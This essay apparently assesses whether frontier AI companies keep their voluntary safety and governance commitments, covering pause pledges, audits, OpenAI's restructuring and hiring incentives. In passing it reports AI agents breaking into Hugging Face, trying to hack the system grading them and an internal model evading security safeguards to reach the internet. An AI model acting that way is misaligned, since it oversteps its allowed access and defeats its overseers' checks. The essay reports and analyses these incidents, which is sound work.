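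Version 3.0 also added requirements for Anthropic to publish a roadmap of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on its models' risks. Anthropic described the goals as public targets, not "hard commitments". Outsiders should therefore learn more about the risks Anthropic is taking but have fewer promises to hold it to.

### Similar conditions at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

Within months of Anthropic's original policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted broadly similar frameworks. Anthropic counts this among the policy's successes. It had hoped for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier companies to publish such frameworks, but this requirement does not itself oblige them to pause development.

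OpenAI made its safeguards depend on competitors before Anthropic did. In its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, it reserved the right to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and judge that relaxing its own rules would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

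The last condition stops OpenAI from becoming the most careless company, but OpenAI could still follow that company in lowering its standards, as long as it stays slightly more careful. On paper, the exception is narrower than Anthropic's. OpenAI may relax its rules only after a rival has released something dangerous, while Anthropic's promise to delay can lapse because a rival is catching up.

Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Meta committed in its own framework that month to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes. That commitment implicitly depends on rivals, because a model can hardly be unique in enabling a catastrophe if a competitor has already released one that does the same.

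All four companies had also joined the 2024 Seoul commitments, which included a pause pledge with no exception for a close race. But each signatory sets its own thresholds, so a company can make a conditional policy consistent with the pledge by writing the condition into its thresholds.

OpenAI's promise about computing power differs from the other cases because the company never openly revised it. In July 2023 it announced a team to work on superalignment, meaning how to keep AI much smarter than people under human control, and said it would give the team, over four years, 20% of the compute it had secured so far. Both of the team's leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Jeremy Kahn of *Fortune* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received the promised share and that managers had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute.

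If the report is right, OpenAI broke its promise, and outsiders could not have detected this by reading its policies. OpenAI had promised a quantity of compute without giving a schedule, and nobody outside the company could measure how much the team used. Keeping the promise also meant giving the team chips that OpenAI could use to compete in the race by training and running its products.

### What the audits measured

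Several groups have tried to check systematically whether AI companies keep their voluntary commitments. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight White House commitments of 2023. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, but the average was a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting their models' weights from theft, where 11 of the 16 scored zero.

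The researchers scored companies only on what they had publicly disclosed. A company that guarded its model weights well but didn't disclose this, perhaps for security reasons, would score zero. The study is better evidence that companies fail to show they keep their promises than that they break them.

After Seoul, the simplest check was whether a signatory had published a framework at all, and by 2025 twelve companies had. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed those twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries, and their scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The assessment measured the quality of the promises, so a company could score well with a framework it ignored.

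For the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on both their documents and their conduct, using 37 indicators in six categories, according to Axios. They relied mostly on published policies, research, news reports, company disclosures and a survey that five of the companies completed. The reviewers described the weakened pause commitments as "moving the goalposts". The industry scored lowest on existential safety.

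The most capable companies did not receive the lowest grades, as they should have if the race simply selected for careless companies. Anthropic came first in the index, and two months later *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a highly critical article, described it as currently winning the race. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, its closest competitors by most accounts, shared second place. DeepSeek failed, and Amodei puts the best Chinese models six to twelve months behind American ones. xAI fits this pattern less well. It fell from fourth to seventh in the index and failed, yet in September *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) still counted it among the four biggest AI companies.

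This counts against the claim that AI races select for promise-breakers, but less than the grades suggest, because some of the good grades may be a result of success. A leading company can afford more safety researchers, longer reports and people to fill in surveys. Its models also come closer to dangerous thresholds, so it has more reason to study them.

The index's method could also have affected the results. All three companies that failed were among the four that did not return the survey, so the reviewers had less information about them. Several reviewers hold strong views on catastrophic risk and may care most about the practices in which Anthropic specialises. Mistral's complaint that the index penalises companies that publish their models' weights is self-interested, but reviewers with other priorities might have judged that practice differently.

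The index also measures companies' precautions rather than whether they keep their promises. A company can have the best precautions in the industry and still have abandoned a promise to do better, which is roughly where Anthropic stood in July. Companies with pledges stayed in front but loosened them, which fits the erosion of promises rather than selection for companies less bound by them. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, put this more harshly, telling Axios that "all of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives".

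None of the audits tracked what happened to a company that kept a burdensome promise while its rivals did not. The slowdowns of 2025 and 2026 come closer to showing what happens to such a company.

### OpenAI's pauses after its models broke out

Anthropic's old policy had already affected one release. In February 2025 the company's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, might help people make biological weapons. Rivals were hurrying to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued Anthropic at more than $61 billion. He ordered rigorous tests anyway. After almost a week the team concluded that the model was less powerful than they had feared, and Anthropic released it, according to Infobae, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting.

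If the model had reached level 3, the policy would have required Anthropic to add stronger safeguards or, if these were not ready, to weaken the model or release it later. So an existing promise shaped the decision at an inconvenient moment. Amodei called the delay painful, but it lasted only days, so it is weak evidence of what Anthropic would have done if keeping the promise had meant a delay of months.

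The slowdowns of 2026 followed much more serious events. In July, OpenAI agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the AI company Hugging Face. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) describes a swarm that attacked targets nobody had asked it to and tried to hack the system that was grading it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists disclosures by Anthropic, Meta and Google between July and September, each involving a model that had broken into at least one other organisation during testing.

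OpenAI responded in August by pausing part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company said it had also delayed its largest planned training run until August 28. An earlier promise may have contributed. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development, as well as before release, for any model at its highest risk level. In August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached that level in cybersecurity.

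In September an internal model got around OpenAI's security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. OpenAI then delayed training of its most powerful models (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). At the end of the month it also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. According to KTVU, the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour.

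The halted release is probably the most expensive of these decisions, because OpenAI had already paid to develop the model, though how much revenue it gave up is unknown. The incident, rather than a pledge, seems to have prompted the September training delay. A company whose models keep escaping also has strong self-interested reasons to pause, since another break-in could bring lawsuits, new laws or the loss of customers. These pauses therefore show that OpenAI will slow down in a close race when something has gone badly wrong, but they are weaker evidence that it would do so to honour a promise.

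### Amodei's call for pacing, and Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei argued that companies should improve their models' capabilities more slowly, though without halting training. His first reason was that AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which was making progress much faster. His second was that a swarm as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could cause catastrophic damage. He feared that such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months.

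He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because nobody knew what to do with the extra time. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people in any significant way, so researchers could learn little from them about controlling models that could. By 2026, he thought, researchers could use an extra year or two to reduce the danger greatly.

He proposed three steps:

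- **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company gives outside evaluators continuing access to its work, much as an employee would have.
- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some forms of this would need government help because of legal obstacles.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

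Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei thinks even full coordination among democracies could slow development only so far, because slowing down by more than America's lead over China would let Chinese projects pull ahead. This applies the "significant lead" condition to countries instead of companies.

Rivals endorsed the essay within nine hours. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that the direction was correct. Agreeing did not yet require anything of them. David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that otherwise people would know the campaign was a bid to capture regulators or an election-season trick. Berkowitz suggested another motive, that legislators were preparing to act and restraint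 might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms.

Anthropic went further on November 30, eleven days after its shares began trading. In a second essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pre-training, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November until at least January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, he said no specific incident or concern had prompted the decision, and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January.

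The company used the time for security and alignment work. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reported that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to this work, mostly from teams that train and run models, and was moving more than 100 others. Mathur also reported that the company had built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

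Amodei called six weeks substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up half of a three-month lead, or between about an eighth and a quarter of a lead of 6 to 12 months over a Chinese competitor. These figures probably overstate the loss, since the company kept working and some of the security work would have been necessary eventually. But they don't account for the researchers who are no longer improving capabilities.

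No earlier promise seems to have required the delay. Amodei presented it as a choice to meet a higher standard, and the policy commits Anthropic to delay only in the situations in its appendix. So Anthropic chose to slow down nine months after giving up its general pledge to pause, which counts against treating the February revision as proof that the company would always put speed first. But a voluntary delay is easier to abandon than a promised one, because Anthropic can resume whenever it considers its progress good enough.

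Anthropic also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and recently paused the general release of new ones. Amodei called the resulting delays costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Yet according to the same report, Anthropic had continued to release models in recent months, including updates to Mythos and Fable, its most advanced lines, so customers may have noticed little difference so far. Investors did not seem alarmed either, as the shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

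*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) criticizes the first essay for a related reason, observing that Amodei was very worried but not worried enough to delay the company's share offering. Anthropic later postponed training, which partly addresses this criticism but not Karpf's broader point that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. Amodei largely accepts that point.

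Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period between training any model that advances the frontier and using it for research intended to make future models more capable. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says*, so Anthropic adopted less than a quarter of the shortest wait he recommended. He called the rule experimental and said the company might lengthen the wait.

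The difference between 14 days and 60 roughly measures how much caution a leading company will accept alone. Amodei wants the law to require more caution from every company. His proposals would let regulators block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This closely resembles Anthropic's original pause pledge, except that it would also bind rivals.

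He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely. This promise has no exception for a close race, but it depends entirely on what Anthropic believes. Zvi Mowshowitz noted on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei had not explained why he thought the company would recognise such a situation and then stop.

So far, rivals have echoed Anthropic's statements more than they have matched its delay. On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared safety standards and evolving limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence, but Lotz reported no new training delay. OpenAI had already paused twice, but its August pause came before Amodei's first essay, and its September pause followed an incident of its own. These events give little support to the idea, from the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, that one company's caution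 leads others to slow down. Anthropic announced its delay only at the end of November, so rivals could still respond.

### Evaluators inside the companies

The embedded-evaluator pledge is different because OpenAI matched it after Anthropic made it. Mowshowitz called both commitments excellent, and Amodei considers the pledge the key to checking all the other promises. Evaluators would verify that a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models.

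Anthropic has carried out part of it. In October it agreed to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR's researchers reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. In November they published an estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and they attributed much of the increase to help from AI.

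The promises to delay in Anthropic's policy apply to models able to double the pace of progress seen between 2018 and 2024. METR's estimate does not show that any model has crossed that threshold, because it compares Anthropic with itself a year earlier and measures a narrower kind of progress. But the estimate is a reason to ask how close the models are, and Anthropic itself makes that judgment.

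The estimate also shows how hard it is to disclose precautions without disclosing progress. Evaluators came in to check safety practices, but the best-known result was a measure of speed, which may prompt close rivals to hurry.

Mowshowitz judged that the pledge had "not entirely survived contact with reality". He wrote that the companies were letting evaluators in, but without the full access of an employee. He attributed this to expense, inconvenience and the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. His explanation does not require bad faith, but the limited access means that outsiders cannot yet treat an evaluator's silence as a sign that nothing is wrong, since the evaluator may not have seen the relevant work.

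Karpf's objection would remain even if the evaluators had perfect access. Amodei compared them to supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors have government authority. METR cannot fine Anthropic, stop a training run or block a release. If it found that the company had broken a promise, it could only tell people, and any penalty would have to come from employees, investors, customers or governments.

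## Founding charters and promises to share the gains

A founding charter can give some person or body legal power over the company, such as the right to dismiss its directors, whereas outside evaluators can only report a broken promise. Companies also tend to make their promises about who will benefit from advanced AI in these charters.

OpenAI's founding promises were unusually ambitious. It began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 to fund the development of its models. It promised that the nonprofit would control the subsidiary and that investors would earn only limited returns. It also promised to stop competing with a safer project that was close to success, and to ensure that AGI benefited all of humanity. In October 2025 OpenAI reorganised its ownership, in what it called a recapitalisation. The four promises fared very differently.

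### Nonprofit control

OpenAI's nonprofit board controlled the for-profit subsidiary and owed its duty to the mission, so in principle it could refuse a profitable product or dismiss the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 but reinstated him within days, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

OpenAI's board could not give up control on its own, because the attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities that are incorporated or hold assets in their states. In Delaware the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which in OpenAI's case means "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). OpenAI's original plan, from December 2024, would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. *November update*, by the critics' group Not For Private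 Gain, describes the nonprofit in that plan as an entirely separate philanthropy with no explicit connection to AI safety. OpenAI changed the plan in 2025 after the two attorneys general pressed it to.

Under the final deal, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds special shares that let it appoint and remove the directors of a new public benefit corporation, OpenAI Group. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the other main concessions, most of which Delaware also obtained:

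- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore stockholders' financial interests.
- The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board.
- Within a year, at least one more foundation director must also stay off the company's board.
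- The company must give the foundation the staff, research and technology it reasonably needs, free of charge. If they disagree about what is reasonable, the foundation's board decides.
- The company must report publicly on its progress towards the mission at least once a year.
- The foundation must give California 21 days' notice before it consents to a change of control or a change in the company's mission.

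These commitments are more credible than a safety policy that a company can rewrite at will. OpenAI cannot end the memorandum without California's written consent, and a San Francisco court will settle any disputes. But the deal lets the foundation's board make the biggest decision, whether to give up its special shares. Under the memorandum, California gets notice of a change of control but no explicit veto.

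The makeup of that board therefore matters a great deal. *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), a critical review of the deal's first year, found that only two of the foundation's 11 directors were not also directors of the company. The second, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, joined on September 9, 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The review concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

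The consumer advocate Robert Weissman took a harsher view, calling the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Some evidence has appeared since. Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, testified in May 2026 that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He said the company had not resisted.

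Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026) found this encouraging, but could not establish when or why the committee had acted. It also found no public sign that the committee, made up of part-time directors, had its own staff to oversee the company. The public also does not know whether anyone told the committee about the earlier escapes that led up to the attack on Hugging Face. The committee has evidently acted, but outsiders cannot tell whether it has ever stopped a release that the company badly wanted.

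### The cap on returns, and SoftBank's condition

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in the new subsidiary, OpenAI promised it a share of future profits capped at 100 times that investment, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word 'safely' from its mission* (2026). Profits beyond investors' caps would go to the nonprofit. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* described the arrangement as a way to share the benefits of AGI and remove the incentive to "capture value without bound" by releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

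Even a cap of 100 times the investment rules out the largest gains, which might attract investors most. By late 2024 investors were in a position to object, and OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that autumn on terms that would turn the money into debt unless it became a more conventional company without capped profits.

SoftBank, a Japanese investment group, then attached a condition to a much larger sum. On March 31, 2025, it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in OpenAI, starting with $10 billion in April. According to SoftBank's *Announcement Regarding Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2025), the second payment, due in December, would be up to $30 billion if OpenAI completed a "recapitalization of its economic waterfall" by the end of the year, or in some circumstances by early 2026. Otherwise it would be $10 billion. An economic waterfall is the order in which a company's owners receive its profits,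 so the condition was directed at arrangements like the cap.

Half of the $40 billion depended on the restructuring. SoftBank planned to pass $10 billion of the total to other investors, so Fortune (2025) described SoftBank's own contribution as falling from $30 billion to $20 billion if OpenAI missed the deadline. Fortune also reported that OpenAI could look for other investors to make up the difference. It might have found them, though probably on worse terms.

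OpenAI completed the recapitalisation on October 28. SoftBank paid the remaining $22.5 billion of its commitment on December 26, and other investors brought the round to $41 billion, according to SoftBank's *Completion of Additional $22.5 Billion Investment in OpenAI* (2025). In February 2026, SoftBank agreed to invest another $30 billion, according to its *Follow-on Investments in OpenAI* (2026).

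SoftBank's published condition concerned how OpenAI divided its profits and did not mention removing the nonprofit from control. SoftBank paid in full even though the nonprofit had kept its power to choose the directors. This suggests that the profit cap, rather than nonprofit control, made it harder for OpenAI to raise money, although investors may have tolerated nonprofit control partly because they expected the nonprofit to interfere little.

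OpenAI's cap has been removed entirely. According to the company's *Our structure*, all shareholders now own the same type of ordinary stock, which gains value in proportion to the company's success. Microsoft received roughly 27% of the company and the foundation about 26%. The company, its staff and its investors all stood to gain from removing the cap. The attorneys general were the only participants whose job was to object on the public's behalf, and they accepted the exchange after Delaware had taken independent financial advice.

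### Whether the foundation's stake is worth more

OpenAI argues that the public got a better promise in return. Bret Taylor, who chairs its board, wrote that the nonprofit now had a "direct path to major resources before AGI arrives" (*Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). Under the cap, the nonprofit might have had to wait many years for investors to reach their limits. ITPro's *Microsoft gives OpenAI restructuring plans the green light* quotes the company's other main argument, that the more OpenAI succeeds, the more the nonprofit's stake will be worth.

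Critics reply that OpenAI's nonprofit gave up something more valuable than what it received. Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History*, a post on his blog thezvi, that the nonprofit had held most of the rights to future profits in a company worth well over $500 billion and had given them up for about a quarter of the stock.

Both sides have a point, because the better arrangement for the nonprofit depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. Suppose, for illustration, that investors and staff could together receive $1 trillion before reaching their caps, and that the nonprofit would get everything above that.

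| Total value to be divided | Nonprofit's part under the caps | Foundation's part at 26% |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1 trillion | Nothing | $0.26 trillion |
| $2 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.52 trillion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

On these assumptions, the foundation does better with ordinary shares if the total is below about $1.35 trillion, and worse above that. The real caps varied, and the old structure was more complicated. The table's "nothing" also understates what the nonprofit gave up, because an uncertain claim on enormous profits is worth something today even if current profits are too small for it to pay out.

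The foundation also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares at a set price. The further the share price is above that set price after 15 years, the more stock the foundation gets. This extra stock would restore some of what the foundation loses in the bottom rows, while sales of new shares to other investors would reduce its percentage.

OpenAI's defence is fairly strong if it becomes a very successful technology company, but much weaker if AGI brings it more wealth than any company has ever had. The cap was designed for that possibility, and so was the windfall clause, in which a company pledges a share of extreme profits.

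### The promise to stop competing and help

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI worried that late-stage AGI development might become a race without time for adequate safety precautions. It said that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting" that project. It expected to work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

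This is the most demanding promise any frontier company has made about the race itself, because it would require OpenAI to give up and help a rival, not just pause. It also leaves OpenAI to judge whether the rival shares its values, is careful enough and is really ahead. In a close race, a company could usually find a reason to decide that its rival fails one of these conditions.

The clause survived the recapitalisation and may have gained some legal force. OpenAI agreed in a memorandum with California that the new company would publish the charter, which it described as the principles the company would use to carry out its mission. But the memorandum does not include changes to the charter among those that need the foundation's written approval.

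Six months later, OpenAI published new principles without the clause. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) expected that OpenAI would sometimes need to collaborate with "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, which is a much looser commitment than leaving the race. He also said that OpenAI would be transparent about when, how and why its operating principles changed, but the document does not explain what happened to the old clause. Euronews (2026) took the new principles to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside.

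The charter, including this clause, was still on OpenAI's website in September 2026, when Not For Private Gain asked the company whether it was still committed to it. OpenAI has therefore neither openly revised this promise nor clearly broken it. Altman had recently said he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year, so the company could hardly treat the question as remote. By then Anthropic had a better safety grade than OpenAI and, in Karpf's view, was winning the race, so a reader of the charter could reasonably ask whether OpenAI had considered helping Anthropic.

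### Benefit for all of humanity

OpenAI's broadest promise bound it least. In its charter, OpenAI says that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity" and commits to using any influence over AGI for the benefit of all. The charter names no amount, date or recipient, so almost any successful business could claim to be keeping that promise.

OpenAI has also repeatedly reworded its mission statement. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) highlights the removal of the word "safely", which Mint found in OpenAI's tax filing for 2024. In the same filing, OpenAI dropped the claim that it was "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return", which had become hard to defend.

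These changes are some evidence of the company's priorities, but the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not its tax form, sets its legal purpose. OpenAI agreed to keep the mission in that certificate unchanged and to give the new company the same mission. OpenAI now needs the foundation's approval to change the company's mission, and the foundation must notify California first.

Outside questions of safety and security, though, the new company's directors may weigh the mission against shareholders' returns as they see fit. The wider public benefits mainly from the company's products and the foundation's grants.

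The OpenAI Foundation's grants have so far been small relative to its holdings. Its interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and it gave away about $41 million that year, or roughly $1 for every $4,000 it held, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025 without setting a deadline, and the following March it pledged at least $1 billion over the next year, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). Not For Private Gain points out that the foundation is exempt from the rule requiring American private foundations to spend about 5% of their assets each year. Under that rule, it would have to spend more than $8 billion a year.

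The nonprofit's record under the cap was even worse. Its expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, the year OpenAI created the subsidiary, and it gave $7.6 million in grants in 2024. A new foundation also needs time to hire people who can spend billions well. So the recapitalisation has probably increased what OpenAI gives away in the near term, while lowering the most it would ever have to give.

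### Musk's failed lawsuit

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI and put $38 million into it in its early years. He sued the company, Altman and Brockman, claiming that they had betrayed the charity's purpose in order to make money. The case could have established whether OpenAI's founding promises legally bound the people who made them.

On May 18, 2026, a nine-person advisory jury deliberated for about two hours and found that Elon Musk had sued OpenAI too late, and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the verdict, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). She dismissed his claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. The Free Press Journal reported that Musk would appeal, and that OpenAI had argued for time limits of three years on the first claim and two on the second. The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when the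 time limit expired was a question of fact, and the jury had substantial evidence for its answer (Fortune, 2026).

The verdict leaves open whether OpenAI broke its promises, but it exposes a weakness in relying on donors to enforce a charter. OpenAI moved away from its original form over about six years, in steps that each looked modest. A donor who sued after the first step might have struggled to show much harm, while one who waited until the harm was obvious risked missing the deadline to sue. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* reports that OpenAI's lawyers also argued that Musk, who owned a competing company, was suing to slow down a rival. The attorneys general got further because they intervened before the restructuring was complete and because OpenAI needed them not to object.

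### DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic

Google bought **DeepMind**, a London laboratory, in 2014, and press reports at the time said the founders had made an ethics board a condition of the sale. Google never publicly named the board's members or described its work. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a more independent legal structure, and that Google had ended the talks.

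DeepMind's bargaining position was strongest before the sale. Afterwards Google owned the company, and no outside regulator or shareholder could insist on the board. The public never learned what powers the board had, so nobody can say whether losing it made DeepMind faster.

**xAI** gave up a much lighter commitment. Musk founded it in 2023 as a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of a public benefit corporation. CNBC reported in August 2025 that xAI had ended this status by May 2024, a few months after Musk first sued OpenAI over OpenAI's move towards profit. The change attracted so little attention that Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* still described xAI as a public benefit corporation in October 2025.

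xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month that it had dropped the status by, but there is no public evidence that investors had asked for the change. Being a benefit corporation does not seem to stop a company from raising money, since both Anthropic and OpenAI have raised far more as public benefit corporations.

Anthropic still has the structure it designed, although its founders hold much of the power. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body with experts in AI safety and public policy, can elect a majority of the company's board but has no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's October 2026 prospectus describes a single founders' share that always carries 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. The Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* reports that the seven founders control this share jointly, and that it will expire about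 three years after the number of founders still at the company falls below three.

The founders cannot overrule the trust on their own. Employees have extra votes on certain special matters, largely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. Mowshowitz writes on thezvi that, as he reads the prospectus, founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Public shareholders cannot overrule it, and Google and Amazon hold non-voting shares.

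The trust therefore offers good protection against investors who want Anthropic to abandon its purpose. It offers much less if the founders change their minds and the staff follow them. It is also unclear what would happen if the trustees lost confidence in the founders, and the directors whom the trustees had elected tried to change the company's course.

### Did dropping the promises help?

The best evidence that a promise was costly is the $20 billion that SoftBank made conditional on OpenAI's restructuring. That money could buy a great deal of computing power, but it was less than a tenth of the $250 billion in cloud services that OpenAI agreed to buy from Microsoft as part of the recapitalisation (Fortune, 2025). By the end of March 2026, OpenAI had raised another $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Paypers' *OpenAI files confidential IPO registration with SEC*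 (2026). Some of those investors might have accepted capped returns, but it is hard to believe that all of them would have at the same price.

Anthropic did not fall behind after OpenAI's restructuring. The Paypers reported that Anthropic's valuation reached $1 trillion on Forge Global, a market for shares in private companies, where OpenAI was valued at about $880 billion in April. So a company can raise enormous sums while giving outside investors little say in how it is run. OpenAI's experience supports this, since investors funded it with the nonprofit still formally in charge.

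But Anthropic is a poor test of whether a company could have kept OpenAI's cap, because it never limited its investors' returns or promised to help a rival finish first. No frontier company has kept a cap like OpenAI's through a race that needed hundreds of billions of dollars. SoftBank's terms suggest this is because investors are willing to give up votes but much less willing to give up the largest profits.

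These cases mostly show promises weakening over time. OpenAI gave up its cap on investor returns under pressure from people whose money it needed, and it kept nonprofit control because two public officials would not let it give that up. xAI is more likely to have been less attached to its promises from the start, because it dropped one that appeared easy to keep. It has not overtaken either of the companies that kept public benefit status.

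## Whether trustworthiness attracts researchers

Investors could press OpenAI to drop its profit cap because the company needed their money. Frontier companies also need researchers, who can make demands of their own. According to *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), relatively few people have the experience to train and improve frontier models, and their work can determine how quickly a company's models get better. If many of them prefer an employer that keeps its promises, that employer may be able to pay them less, or hire people its rivals cannot get at any price. Hiring a researcher from a rival can also set the rival back.

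For trustworthiness to change who wins by attracting researchers, enough of the best researchers must care about an employer's conduct to sacrifice something for it. They must also be able to tell a company that keeps its promises from one that only claims to. Rivals must be unable to make up the difference with money. And the trusted company must gain more from the researchers it attracts than it loses by keeping its promises.

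Savings on pay alone would probably not be enough. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026) reports that $7.33 billion of Anthropic's $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025 went on computing. Even if the rest had all gone on pay, and staff had accepted a third less than the going rate, the company would have saved at most about $2.7 billion. Trust would have to help mainly by attracting people who would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

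### What hiring experiments found

Economists have tested whether an employer's good works attract staff, though not in AI. In a 2019 study, Daniel Hedblom, Brent Hickman and John List set up a firm, hired people for data-entry work, and varied both the wage and whether the firm presented the work as socially oriented. The social message increased the number of applicants by 25%, about as much as a 36% higher wage would have. It also attracted people who worked faster and made fewer mistakes.

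Burbano (2016), in *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements*, recruited freelancers for short jobs on two online marketplaces without telling them they were in an experiment. She told some of them about the employer's social responsibility and recorded what payment they would accept. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, where jobs rarely pay more than a dollar, the message made little difference to the average worker, but the best performers, who normally demand higher pay, gave up that premium. On Elance, where jobs are typically worth hundreds of dollars, freelancers who received the message bid 44% less, and the best qualified lowered their bids slightly more than the rest.

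The response of the best workers is encouraging for the counterclaim, because a frontier company depends on them far more than on the average applicant. Survey evidence from the Mechanical Turk experiment suggested that workers responded this way because they took the message as a sign that the employer was trustworthy and would treat them fairly. If so, even a selfish researcher has a reason to prefer a company that keeps its word to outsiders.

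A good reputation may also affect how people work once they are hired. *Getting Gig Workers to Do More by Doing Good* (Burbano, 2019) reports experiments in which a message about charitable giving made gig workers more willing to do extra work. But *When Corporate Social Responsibility Backfires* (List and Momeni, 2020), a study that employed more than 1,500 people, found that 24% more of them misbehaved when the firm used social responsibility. One explanation is moral licensing, in which people who feel they have done some good allow themselves to behave worse. Something similar could happen at an AI company, where staff who believe they work for the responsible developer might feel more comfortable about racing.

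These findings apply only loosely to AI researchers. A freelancer who bids 44% less for a $300 job gives up $132, while a researcher who turned down Meta in 2025 may have given up more than $100 million. A pause pledge could also leave a researcher with no model to train, whereas an employer's gift to charity doesn't change the job.

A worse problem for the counterclaim is that the experiments measured the return to appearing responsible, which a company can get without keeping any costly promises. The freelancers responded to a message they could not easily check, and Burbano's employer on Mechanical Turk did not exist. An unscrupulous company could get the same discount by sending the same message, at least until somebody caught it. AI researchers are harder to fool, because they have friends at rival companies and can see for themselves once they join.

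### Which companies hire and keep researchers

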